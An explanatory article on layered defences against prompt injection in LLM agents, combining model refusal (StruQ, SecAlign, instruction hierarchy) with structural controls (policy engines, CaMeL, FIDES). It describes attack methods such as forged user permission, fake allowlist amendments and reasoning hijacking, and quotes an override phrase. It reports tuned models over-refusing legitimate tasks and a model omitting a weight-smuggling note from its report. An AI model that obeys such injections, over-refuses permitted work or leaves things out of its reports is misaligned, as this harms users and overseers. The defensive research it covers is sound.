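# Defence in depth against prompt injection: combining model refusal with structural blocking

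## Prompt injection and the two ways of stopping it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. In a chatbot that can only write replies, the usual damage is a bad answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same string can be harmless there and dangerous in a system with permission to write to a database. Developers defend against the attack by training the model to decline planted instructions and by building the surrounding software to block certain actions whatever the model outputs.

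### What an agent does with an email

Agents are the systems most at risk. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines an agent as hybrid software that joins conventional programs to one or more language models, usually with a memory and a set of tools. Some tools, such as a search or a file reader, fetch information. Others change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. The acting model is the language model that plans the task and requests the use of these tools, and each request is a tool call.

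*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop. The user supplies a task. In round k, the model reads its context, cₖ₋₁, which holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the task, and a record of everything so far. The model then outputs either "stop" or a call to a tool with specific arguments. The software runs the call and appends a record of the turn, τₖ, including the result, to the context: cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ. A conventional agent never removes anything from the context, so whatever a tool returned in round one is still there in round ten.

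Suppose an assistant can open emails, send emails and make bank payments. Its user asks it to go through the inbox and pay this month's invoice from a supplier. The inbox contains the genuine invoice and two emails from an attacker. One looks like a note from the supplier and contains an instruction to send the payment to a different account. The other is unrelated to invoices but contains a request to forward the user's private mail to an outside address. The assistant has to open emails to do its job, and after a few rounds all three messages are in its context alongside the user's request.

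Wen and colleagues would class the forwarding request as control-flow manipulation, because it produces a tool call that the task didn't need. The change of payee is data-flow manipulation, because the assistant makes the kind of call the user wanted, a payment, but with one wrong argument. This difference matters for almost every defence, since a payment to the wrong account looks much like a correct one from the outside.

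### Instructions and data in one stream

Microsoft (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software joins the external text to the user's instruction and passes them to the model as a single input. Nothing after that point marks which part is external. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model does not handle "data" and "instructions" separately and only ever predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one).

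Older technologies had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s, a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases had SQL injection, in which text from a web form ran as a database command, and parameterised queries fixed it by keeping the command separate from the values. David C argues that language models have no equivalent place to make this separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The post prefers an older security concept, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that an unprivileged attacker can trick into using its privileges. The invoice assistant fits this description well because it has the user's authority to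 pay and to send.

In direct injection, the attacker supplies the text through the user's side of the conversation, and is typically the user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the system will fetch later, and the user is the victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, among other systems. Their delivery routes included web pages retrieved by search and emails sent to a victim's assistant. Both hostile emails in the invoice case are indirect injections. Neither is a jailbreak, which gets a model to break its safety policies. Paying an account and forwarding a message are ordinary requests to make of an assistant, and they are harmful here because they come from an attacker.

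A planted instruction stays in the agent's context, so it has more than one chance to work. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on four-round tasks and found that attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection first appeared in round one, 15.4% when it appeared in round two and 5.9% in round three. They attribute the gap to the model rereading the injection at every later step, though differences between the tasks in each group may explain part of it. The pattern still suggests a higher risk for an assistant that starts by reading the whole inbox.

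### Refusal, control and the check in between

In behavioural refusal, the acting model itself declines to follow an injected instruction, because of its training or the developer's prompt. For example, the assistant opens the forwarding email, does not follow the instruction in it, and carries on looking for the invoice.

A structural control is a fixed rule or barrier in the software around the model that determines which actions can happen, whatever an attacker has persuaded the model to do. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes one type, a policy engine that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Its examples suit the invoice case. One policy might block every purchase over $500 and require the user's confirmation for those between $100 and $500. Another might block external email just after the agent has processed data from a known suspicious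 source, unless the user approves.

A model-based check falls between model refusal and structural blocking. It uses a separate classifier or language model to judge incoming text or proposed actions. An attacker who fools the acting model does not automatically fool the check, but the check is still a model reading material that the attacker wrote or influenced, so the attacker can fool it too.

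Microsoft sorts defences by the guarantee they give. A probabilistic defence lowers the chance of an attack getting through, while a deterministic one can rule out a particular attack. This distinction is useful but can mislead. *LivePI* (2026), for instance, describes a first layer that scans prompts for suspicious patterns by deterministic matching. It always gives the same verdict on the same text, but an attacker can reword the text, and David C warns against relying on such filters for this reason. A better test is whether an attacker can change a defence's decision by choosing the words. The pattern filter fails this test even though it contains no model.

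| Measure | What decides | Can an email's wording change the decision? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The acting model | Yes | Behavioural refusal |
| Delimiters around outside text | The acting model, with a hint about where the text came from | Yes | Behavioural refusal |
| Input classifier | A second model | Yes | Model-based check |
| Tool allowlist | A list fixed before the agent reads anything | No | Structural control |
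| Sandbox | Limits on files, processes or network access | No | Structural control |
| Human approval | A person, at a stop that the software enforces | The stop, no; the person, yes | Mixed |

Delimiters are less structural than they look, because they depend on the model obeying the system prompt. In Microsoft's version, called Spotlighting, software puts random markers around the untrusted text, inserts a special character throughout it or encodes it, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text.

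Human approval is harder to classify. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) classes every arrangement that ends with a human reviewer as non-deterministic, and Kim and colleagues note that frequent approval requests tire people, who then approve things without checking them. Someone asked to confirm the altered payment could easily miss the change, because the supplier and amount would be right and few people know the account number by heart.

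The measures also act at different moments. A classifier can scan each email before the acting model sees it, which works best on crude attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more developed attack from 2025, a real email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, which worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says classifiers usually miss such fully developed attacks because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Training and delimiters act next, while the model reads and plans. Allowlists, policy engines and approval apply after the model proposes a call, and a sandbox limits what the call can reach when it runs.

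An allowlist fully stops the forwarding email if the task needs no outgoing mail, because the developer can leave out the sending tool and injected text can't restore it. The allowlist doesn't stop the changed payee, because the assistant must be able to pay. A control would need to check the arguments of the payment call, for example by allowing payments only to accounts the user had saved earlier. That rule would also block payments to a supplier who really has changed banks. A spending limit would reduce the possible loss but not prevent it.

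Controls on tool calls also don't check what the model tells the user. *LivePI* points out that gating acts only after the model has read and reasoned over the prompt, so a planted instruction can already have shaped the plan and the response. Even if the software blocks a payment, the assistant could still tell its user that the supplier has a new account number.

### What a designer expects from two layers

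Defence in depth means placing several protections one behind another, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. Microsoft compares its own approach to the mitigations in ordinary software that keep a memory bug from becoming a working exploit. Its designers assume that some injections will succeed and try to limit the damage. Díaz and colleagues argue for combining fixed rules with a model's judgement because each is weak alone. Fixed rules lack context, so a simple one cannot distinguish "summarise this document and send it" from theft of the document, while a model can weigh context but offers no guarantee. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT, which typically try to extract secrets from a conversation, fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. For the rest, it has a mechanism that detects when information from the conversation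 would go to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transmission. OpenAI gives no figures for either layer.

A designer who adds a second layer expects harm to require both layers to fail, so the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that no layer stops, should be well below the miss rate of either layer alone. The designer also expects ordinary work to carry on much as before. The design itself guarantees neither result. Kim and colleagues warn that one mechanism can weaken another, as when a sanitiser strips out safety instructions that a later guardrail relies on, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang hold that point defences rarely compose. Whether adding the second kind of layer to the first produces the expected results is therefore an empirical question.

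### AgentDojo and its three measures

Answering this requires a test in which the agent has real work to do while someone interferes with it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that researchers still use. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and changeable state, such as the contents of an inbox. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals from the same setting, giving 629 security cases. The bank setting closely resembles the invoice example. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

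Ordinary code scores each run by checking the final state of the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four suites.

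AgentDojo yields three numbers:

- Attack success rate: the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- Benign task completion: the share of user tasks that the agent finishes with no attack present.
- Task completion under attack: the share of security cases in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly and without any side effect the attacker wanted.

For the invoice assistant, the third measure counts only the runs in which the assistant pays the genuine supplier and leaks no private email. This is not the same as one minus the attack success rate, because an assistant that stops working whenever it sees a strange email scores zero on both the third measure and the attack success rate.

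This is why a low attack success rate means little by itself. An agent that does nothing is perfectly safe by that measure. In the 2024 results, attacks on Cohere's Command R+ succeeded in under 1% of cases, but the model finished only 25% of its tasks even when nobody was attacking it. GPT-4o finished 69% of its tasks without attacks, and 48% of attacks on it succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues observed that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. Newer models have long overtaken both of these, but a low attack success rate can still be misread in this way.

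Attack success rates can be similarly misleading when comparing defences. Debenedetti and colleagues added a classifier to GPT-4o that aborted the run whenever it flagged a tool's output, and attack success dropped to 8%. With a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted text, attack success was 7.5%. Under attack, however, the agent with the filter completed 56% of its tasks, compared with 50% with no defence, while the agent with the classifier completed only 21% because the classifier raised too many false alarms. The filter cannot stop an attack that needs only the tools the task requires, as in the changed payee example, and this was true of 17% of the cases.

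An attacker may also want only to stop the agent from working. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected text meant only to make an agent refuse legitimate work. The supplier then goes unpaid, but a table of attack success rates for theft and data leaks would not include this attack.

Even when the agent finishes its work, a failed attack does not prove that the model refused anything. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates principled rejection, in which the model detects that the instruction is illegitimate, from incidental bypass, in which the instruction is so remote from the task that the model never takes it up. Better safety training strengthens principled rejection, but incidental bypass can disappear as soon as an attacker writes something closer to the user's request, such as a note about the supplier's bank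 details. AgentDojo's original attacks were mostly generic texts fixed in advance, so those figures come from a static test, and attackers who adapted to published defences have since defeated most of them. Debenedetti and colleagues tried one defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. It did reasonably well against their own attack, but they thought it unlikely to withstand an adaptive one.

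## How models are trained to refuse injected instructions, and what that can guarantee

Unlike repeating the user's request after every tool call, training changes the model's weights, making it less likely to act on an instruction that arrives in a web page or an email. This is difficult because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions, and an agent has to follow them to be useful. The extra training must therefore teach it whose instructions to follow.

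### From ranked instructions to automated attackers

Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks text by source, with the developer's system prompt at the top, the user's messages below it and the output of tools at the bottom. Training examples place conflicting instructions at different ranks, and the correct answer is the one the model would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. In the invoice case, the request to forward private mail arrives in the output of the email tool, so the model should ignore it and keep looking for the invoice.

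*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how StruQ, short for structured queries, uses reserved delimiters to separate an instruction field from a data field and fine-tunes the model to favour the instruction field. The software strips these delimiters from incoming text so that an email, for example, cannot fake the start of a new instruction. In some training examples, the data field contains a planted instruction, and the model learns to reproduce an answer that responds only to the real instruction.

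SecAlign adds a bad answer to each example. Given a prompt x with an injection in its data, the good answer y₊ does what the user asked and the bad answer y₋ obeys the injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs. The standard DPO loss for one pair is:

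L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy made before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that controls how far π can move from π₀. The loss falls as π favours y₊ over y₋ more strongly than π₀ does. StruQ only trains the model towards the good answer, while SecAlign also trains it away from the bad one.

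These methods trained models on attacks that researchers had prepared in advance, and Li and colleagues note that crude patterns such as "ignore previous message" dominated the data. The leading laboratories now generate attacks during training. An automated attacker writes an injection, the agent works through a simulated task that contains it, and a grader records whether the attack worked. The laboratory then trains the agent on the successful attacks, often by reinforcement learning, and the attacker searches for weaknesses in the new version. In December 2025, OpenAI described such a loop for its browser agent, whose attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for refusing injections planted in simulated web pages.

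These companies do not present the result as a complete fix. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in the same month that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Why training gives no guarantee

Training lowers the average loss over a set of examples but doesn't limit the loss in the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. In the notation above, the model's chance of obeying an injection is π(y₋|x), and the attacker writes part of x. A model with almost no loss on its training pairs can still give y₋ a high probability for some wording that its training didn't cover. Reserved delimiters don't remove the problem, because only learned behaviour determines how the marked text affects the answer.

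Some attacks contain no competing instruction. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes an attack that leaves the user's task unchanged but plants false criteria for carrying it out. For example, an email being checked for spam might state that only emails with links now count as spam. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, this attack flipped 92.7% of the spam verdicts the model had originally got right. A defensive instruction in the prompt lowered this only to 86.9%, although it cut the success rate of one conventional attack from 100% to 64.2%. Liu and colleagues report that false criteria can also get past StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore planted commands. An invoice assistant would face the same problem if an email offered a plausible but false rule for deciding which of two bank accounts is current.

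Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 and Mistral tuned with StruQ and SecAlign, using prompts that contained no attack. Their main experiment put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the untuned Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions. After StruQ tuning, it refused 90% of the second questions but only 6% of the first, and its accuracy on the second questions fell from 62% to 5%. SecAlign raised refusals of the second question to 34% on Llama 3 and to almost 90% on Mistral. In the training data, an attack often appears as an extra task after the real one, so a model can score well in training by refusing whatever comes last. Such a model then refuses the second task when a user legitimately asks for two.

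The study's other findings are weaker. Li and colleagues write that a single trigger word, such as "override", raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from an external filter rather than a tuned model. On harmless prompts containing such words, three of the four tuned models refused 5 to 12 percentage points more often than their untuned versions, and the fourth refused slightly less often. Li and colleagues also claim that tuned models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but nearly all the average scores behind this claim match those from the two-question prompts, so it adds little separate evidence. Both base models are also well behind those laboratories now deploy. The study shows that this kind of training can go wrong in a particular way, but not how often this happens in current products.

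### Refusal rules written into the prompt

Developers who cannot retrain a model can write refusal rules into its system prompt. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) reports a test of this on a concert-ticket assistant. The assistant's one tool fetched any web address the model gave it, and the attacks tried to make the model open internal administration pages. With no special rules, direct attacks (those typed into the chat) had at least some success against five of the seven models and none against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack on all seven models.

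The indirect attack was a false notice, hidden in a concert review, that the list of permitted addresses had been extended. The assistant read the review for an ordinary user. Six models ignored the notice, including GPT-oss, which had followed an injected review in five of ten trials without the rules. Llama 3.3 complied in all ten trials, up from six without the rules.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama 3.3. Their data cannot establish this, because the text of the attack also differed between the two conditions. All ten trials also ran in a single conversation, so an early success may have made later ones more likely. The failure still illustrates that an allowlist in a system prompt is only a request to the model, and an attacker can claim to amend it in a planted sentence. If the same list were in the fetching tool's code, nothing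 in the review could change it.

### What repeated attempts do to a low attack rate

A trained refusal works only some of the time, so an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The best-known success rates for repeated injection attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

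According to the system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, such figures are based on attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan ran a competition in which thousands of people attacked leading models, then kept a set of attacks that worked on several of them. The attacks are therefore unusually strong, but they come from a fixed pool and did not adapt to Opus 4.5. The card's text gives none of the three numbers. It describes one set of results for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and notes that success rates were higher in the combined set. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes the 4.7% just after remarking that direct attacks still often worked, so the figure probably belongs to the combined set and should not be read as a rate for indirect injection alone.

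The reported success rate after a hundred attempts is 63%, rather than the 99% expected if attempts were independent, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of cases, and each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which almost exactly matches the reported pattern. Other mixtures would fit too, and a different kind of attack might succeed in the resistant cases. But any variation in difficulty lowers the combined rate below the independent one, because the cases that withstand early attempts tend to be the harder ones.

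Anthropic has since retired this benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it uses a newer test that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and other developers. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and covers only indirect injection. The table shows the results of this test and of two others in which attackers refined their attempts. All three were run without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

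| Model and test | Attempts | Average success per attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
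| Opus 5, adaptive coding attacks | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) | 67% |
| Opus 5, browser attacks | 10 | 3.7% | 8.5% (11 of 129 scenarios) | 31% |

The 63% and 2% figures can't be used to measure progress because the attacks, the scenarios and the number of attempts all changed. It is fair to compare Opus 4.8, at 5.5%, with Opus 5, at 2.0%. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include some, so GPT-5.6 Sol might do worse than 20.0% without them.

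A model's score in one setting is also a poor guide to its score in another. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in only 2.6% of cases on the newer benchmark, but 29.7% of all attempts succeeded in the browser test. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6. The model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt.

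Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If 10,000 assistants each read one hostile email and the success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is 20, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts are strongly correlated, as they might be when every assistant runs the same model and reads the same email, the actual number of successes is likely to be either near zero or very large.

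### The argument from contextual integrity

Better training may lower these rates further, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that some failures would remain however good the training became. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Five things describe each flow: the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be passed on. For example, a clinic may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

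Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. In their account, an injection supplies a false value for one of the five, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. The fake supplier email to the invoice assistant gives a false sender. If the supplier had written it, paying the new account would be correct.

Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In the genuine case, the supplier has changed banks, and in the attack case, a criminal has written the same email. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of error is p in the attack case, by paying, and 1 − p in the genuine case, by not paying. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more, whatever value of p training produces.

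The proof is sound but narrow in scope. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If the assistant can check the account against a record that the attacker cannot alter, the two cases no longer look the same and the result does not apply. The theorem also does not establish how common these pairs are. An agent could make very few errors overall if most of its work contained enough evidence to separate real requests from false ones.

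Their experiments show how easily an attacker can produce a convincing context. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a mailbox and asked it only to summarise messages, while a second instance of the same model rewrote hostile emails in response to feedback. Across 150 cases, the rewritten emails got the assistant to send an email without authorisation 96.7% of the time, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. Without further changes, the rewritten emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4.

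But this setup favoured the attacker. The system prompt told the assistant to send email whenever it judged this appropriate, without asking the user first. The assistant also had no way to check whether the user had written the forged message, which a real mail system could do by searching the sent folder. So the high success rate was due to these missing checks as well as the theoretical limit.

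Other failures in the paper involved no deception, and clearer instructions fixed many of them. In one experiment, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with an unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed approval, both rates fell to zero, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

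Training a model to resist planted commands does not necessarily teach it to judge whether it has permission to act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 with a SecAlign-trained version on tasks where the user had asked only for a summary. When an email claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, Llama 3.3 sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and the SecAlign version in 88.2%. When the email made no such claim, the rates were 49.8% and 85.1%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler setting, in which external content never justifies an action. The result covers only one model and one defence.

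The theorem also covers structural rules. A rule that forbids payments to new accounts sets p to zero, which stops the attack but also blocks every supplier who really has changed banks. A rule can be worse than a model at telling the two cases apart, because it usually considers fewer facts. However, the designer chooses in advance which error to accept, and the attacker cannot change that choice by writing a better email.

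Blocking is clearly the better choice for some actions. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs $10,000 and delaying a genuine one costs $50. If the available evidence cannot distinguish them, blocking is cheaper whenever more than about 0.5% of such requests are fraudulent. For routine replies to colleagues, letting the agent act could be the better choice by the same calculation. A structural control can also avoid the trade-off by adding evidence, for instance by requiring confirmation through a phone number the user saved earlier. This helps only if the attacker cannot control that evidence.

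### Judging meaning and telling the user

A model can use information that a fixed rule would ignore, such as a mismatch between the bank account in an email and the one on the invoice, or a sudden demand for payment within the hour from a supplier who has always written formally. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts would block the payment in either case, but it wouldn't identify what was wrong with the email. The model can also flag false information that never leads to a tool call, such as a planted claim that the user needs to ring a new number about an overdue bill.

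Current models sometimes recognise deception. In the contextual integrity experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified one of the original emails as a prompt injection and pointed out that the claim of permission came from the sender. After the attacker rewrote the email to include a forged message from the user, the model mistook the same claim for the user's own instruction.

Training a model to resist injections can make it worse at warning the user about them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Llama 3.3 and its SecAlign-trained version about 4,300 emails containing injections written for a public contest, and asked for a summary with an alert about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 54.6%.

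Anthropic found a related problem in early versions of Opus 4.5. In one simulated test, the model found a fictional note from a previous copy of itself on how to smuggle out its weights, and did not mention the note in its report. Anthropic attributes this to training the model to ignore suspicious tool outputs. An invoice assistant that behaved the same way would pay the right account without telling its user that someone had tried to redirect the money.

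## How structural controls block actions, and what they leave open

A structural control can stop a payment even when the model's reasoning fully supports making it, because the payment must also pass a check in the surrounding software. The protection this gives depends on what information the check receives and who wrote its rules.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

This kind of check is called a reference monitor, and the idea goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A current US government control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing".

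In the invoice case, the check must always run, so the assistant can have no other route to the bank, such as a script that contacts it directly. The check must be tamperproof, so the list of approved accounts can't sit in a file the assistant can edit. It must also be small enough for people to work out everything it will do, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) uses these requirements as a checklist for agent defences.

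A reference monitor also needs a policy to enforce. The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. An assistant paying one invoice needs to read mail and make one payment, but not to forward anything. David C quotes a version for agents: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order payments from the user's account, so an assistant that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

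Applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice that arrives by email. Most of the designs below are meant to let the assistant do useful work while keeping the protection.

### Why parameterised queries have no exact equivalent

Parameterised queries keep the command separate from the user's input because the database parses the command first and fills in the input afterwards. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no grammar that does this.

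A designer can fix the sequence of tool calls before any model reads untrusted text, and let the text supply only the arguments. The text then can't change the plan, just as input to a parameterised query can't change the command. Neither method checks that the values are correct. A parameterised query can store a false account number, and a fixed plan can still send a payment to the wrong account if an email supplies the payee.

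### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models and an ordinary program. The privileged model receives the user's request and can issue tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The program, called the controller, runs the tool calls, stores their results in named variables, and shows the privileged model only the names.

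For the invoice, the privileged model requests the supplier's latest email, which the controller stores as $VAR1. The privileged model then has the quarantined model extract the account and amount from $VAR1. The controller stores the result as $VAR2, and the privileged model requests a payment using $VAR2. If the inbox contains the attacker's request to forward private mail, only the quarantined model can receive it, and that model can't send anything. Willison allows one exception to this separation, which is that the privileged model may receive an answer that ordinary code can check against a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

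The pattern guarantees that untrusted text cannot directly control which tools the privileged model uses, as long as the controller never passes that text to the model by mistake. Willison considered such mistakes a serious risk because every new feature could introduce one. He also called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complex and makes the experience worse for users.

The dual-LLM pattern does not protect the arguments of tool calls. If the quarantined model reads a fake supplier email, it can put the attacker's account into the variable $VAR2, and the controller will pay that account. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the later system CaMeL, identified this flaw using a similar case, in which an attacker changes the address to which an assistant sends a document.

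### CaMeL and the changed payee

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") keeps the two models and adds a check on where each value came from. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A reading model with no tools extracts values from untrusted content in a required format. A custom interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources and permitted readers, and applies a policy before each tool call. Any value computed from an untrusted value is also untrusted.

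This simplified pseudocode shows how CaMeL would handle the changed payee:

```
# Plan, written before any model reads the email
email   = get_latest_email(from = "supplier")
invoice = reading_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_money(to = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)

# Sources recorded by the interpreter
email             outside sender
invoice.account   outside sender, via reading model
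invoice.amount    outside sender, via reading model

# Policy for send_money
if every source of "to" is trusted: allow
otherwise: refuse, or ask the user
```

The interpreter stops the payment without judging whether the email is genuine. Rewording the email makes no difference, because the record of its source stays the same. But the interpreter also stops payment of a genuine invoice, since that account number came from an email too.

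The planning model can avoid this problem by taking the account from a trusted record:

```
account = get_saved_payee("supplier")
send_money(to = account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

The payment can no longer use the attacker's account number. The amount still comes from the email, so a false invoice could make the payment too large. A stricter policy could also require the amount to come from a trusted source, but then the user would have to supply or approve the amount.

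CaMeL prevents untrusted text from changing the plan and lets untrusted values reach a tool only where the policy allows it. These guarantees hold only if the user's request is genuine, the source records and policies are correct, and the interpreter has no exploitable bugs. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who finds such rules hard to get right even after two decades of work in application security.

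Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

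Task completion can fall much further with a weaker planning model. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including only 6 of the 16 in the banking setting. Some plans failed to do what the user wanted, and others broke a policy. CaMeL's task completion was also low in a later comparison of several defences.

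Tallam and Miller suggest blocking fewer tasks by matching each check to the risk of the action. Reading public data would need only a basic check, moving a file within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need the full check and strong approval. They do not test this scheme on agents.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planning model normally writes its program before seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planning model works step by step while the software tracks labels on everything the model reads.

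Each item has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people allowed to read it. When the software combines items, the result is untrusted if any item is, and only people allowed to read every item may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES can enforce two kinds of policy. The integrity policy allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted:

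ℓ(tool) ⊔ ℓ(argument₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argumentₙ) = T

Here ℓ is a label, and ⊔ combines labels by the rule above. The confidentiality policy allows a message only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people allowed to read its contents. It would block an attempt to forward private mail to the attacker even if the planning model had complied with the request. It would not prevent the attacker from influencing other actions, so Costa and colleagues also use the integrity policy.

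With these rules alone, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every consequential action after it. FIDES avoids this by storing a value in a variable, hidden from the planning model, whenever revealing the value would make the conversation less trusted. The model can still pass the variable to a tool. For instance, a policy may let the body of a message come from an untrusted source but require a trusted recipient.

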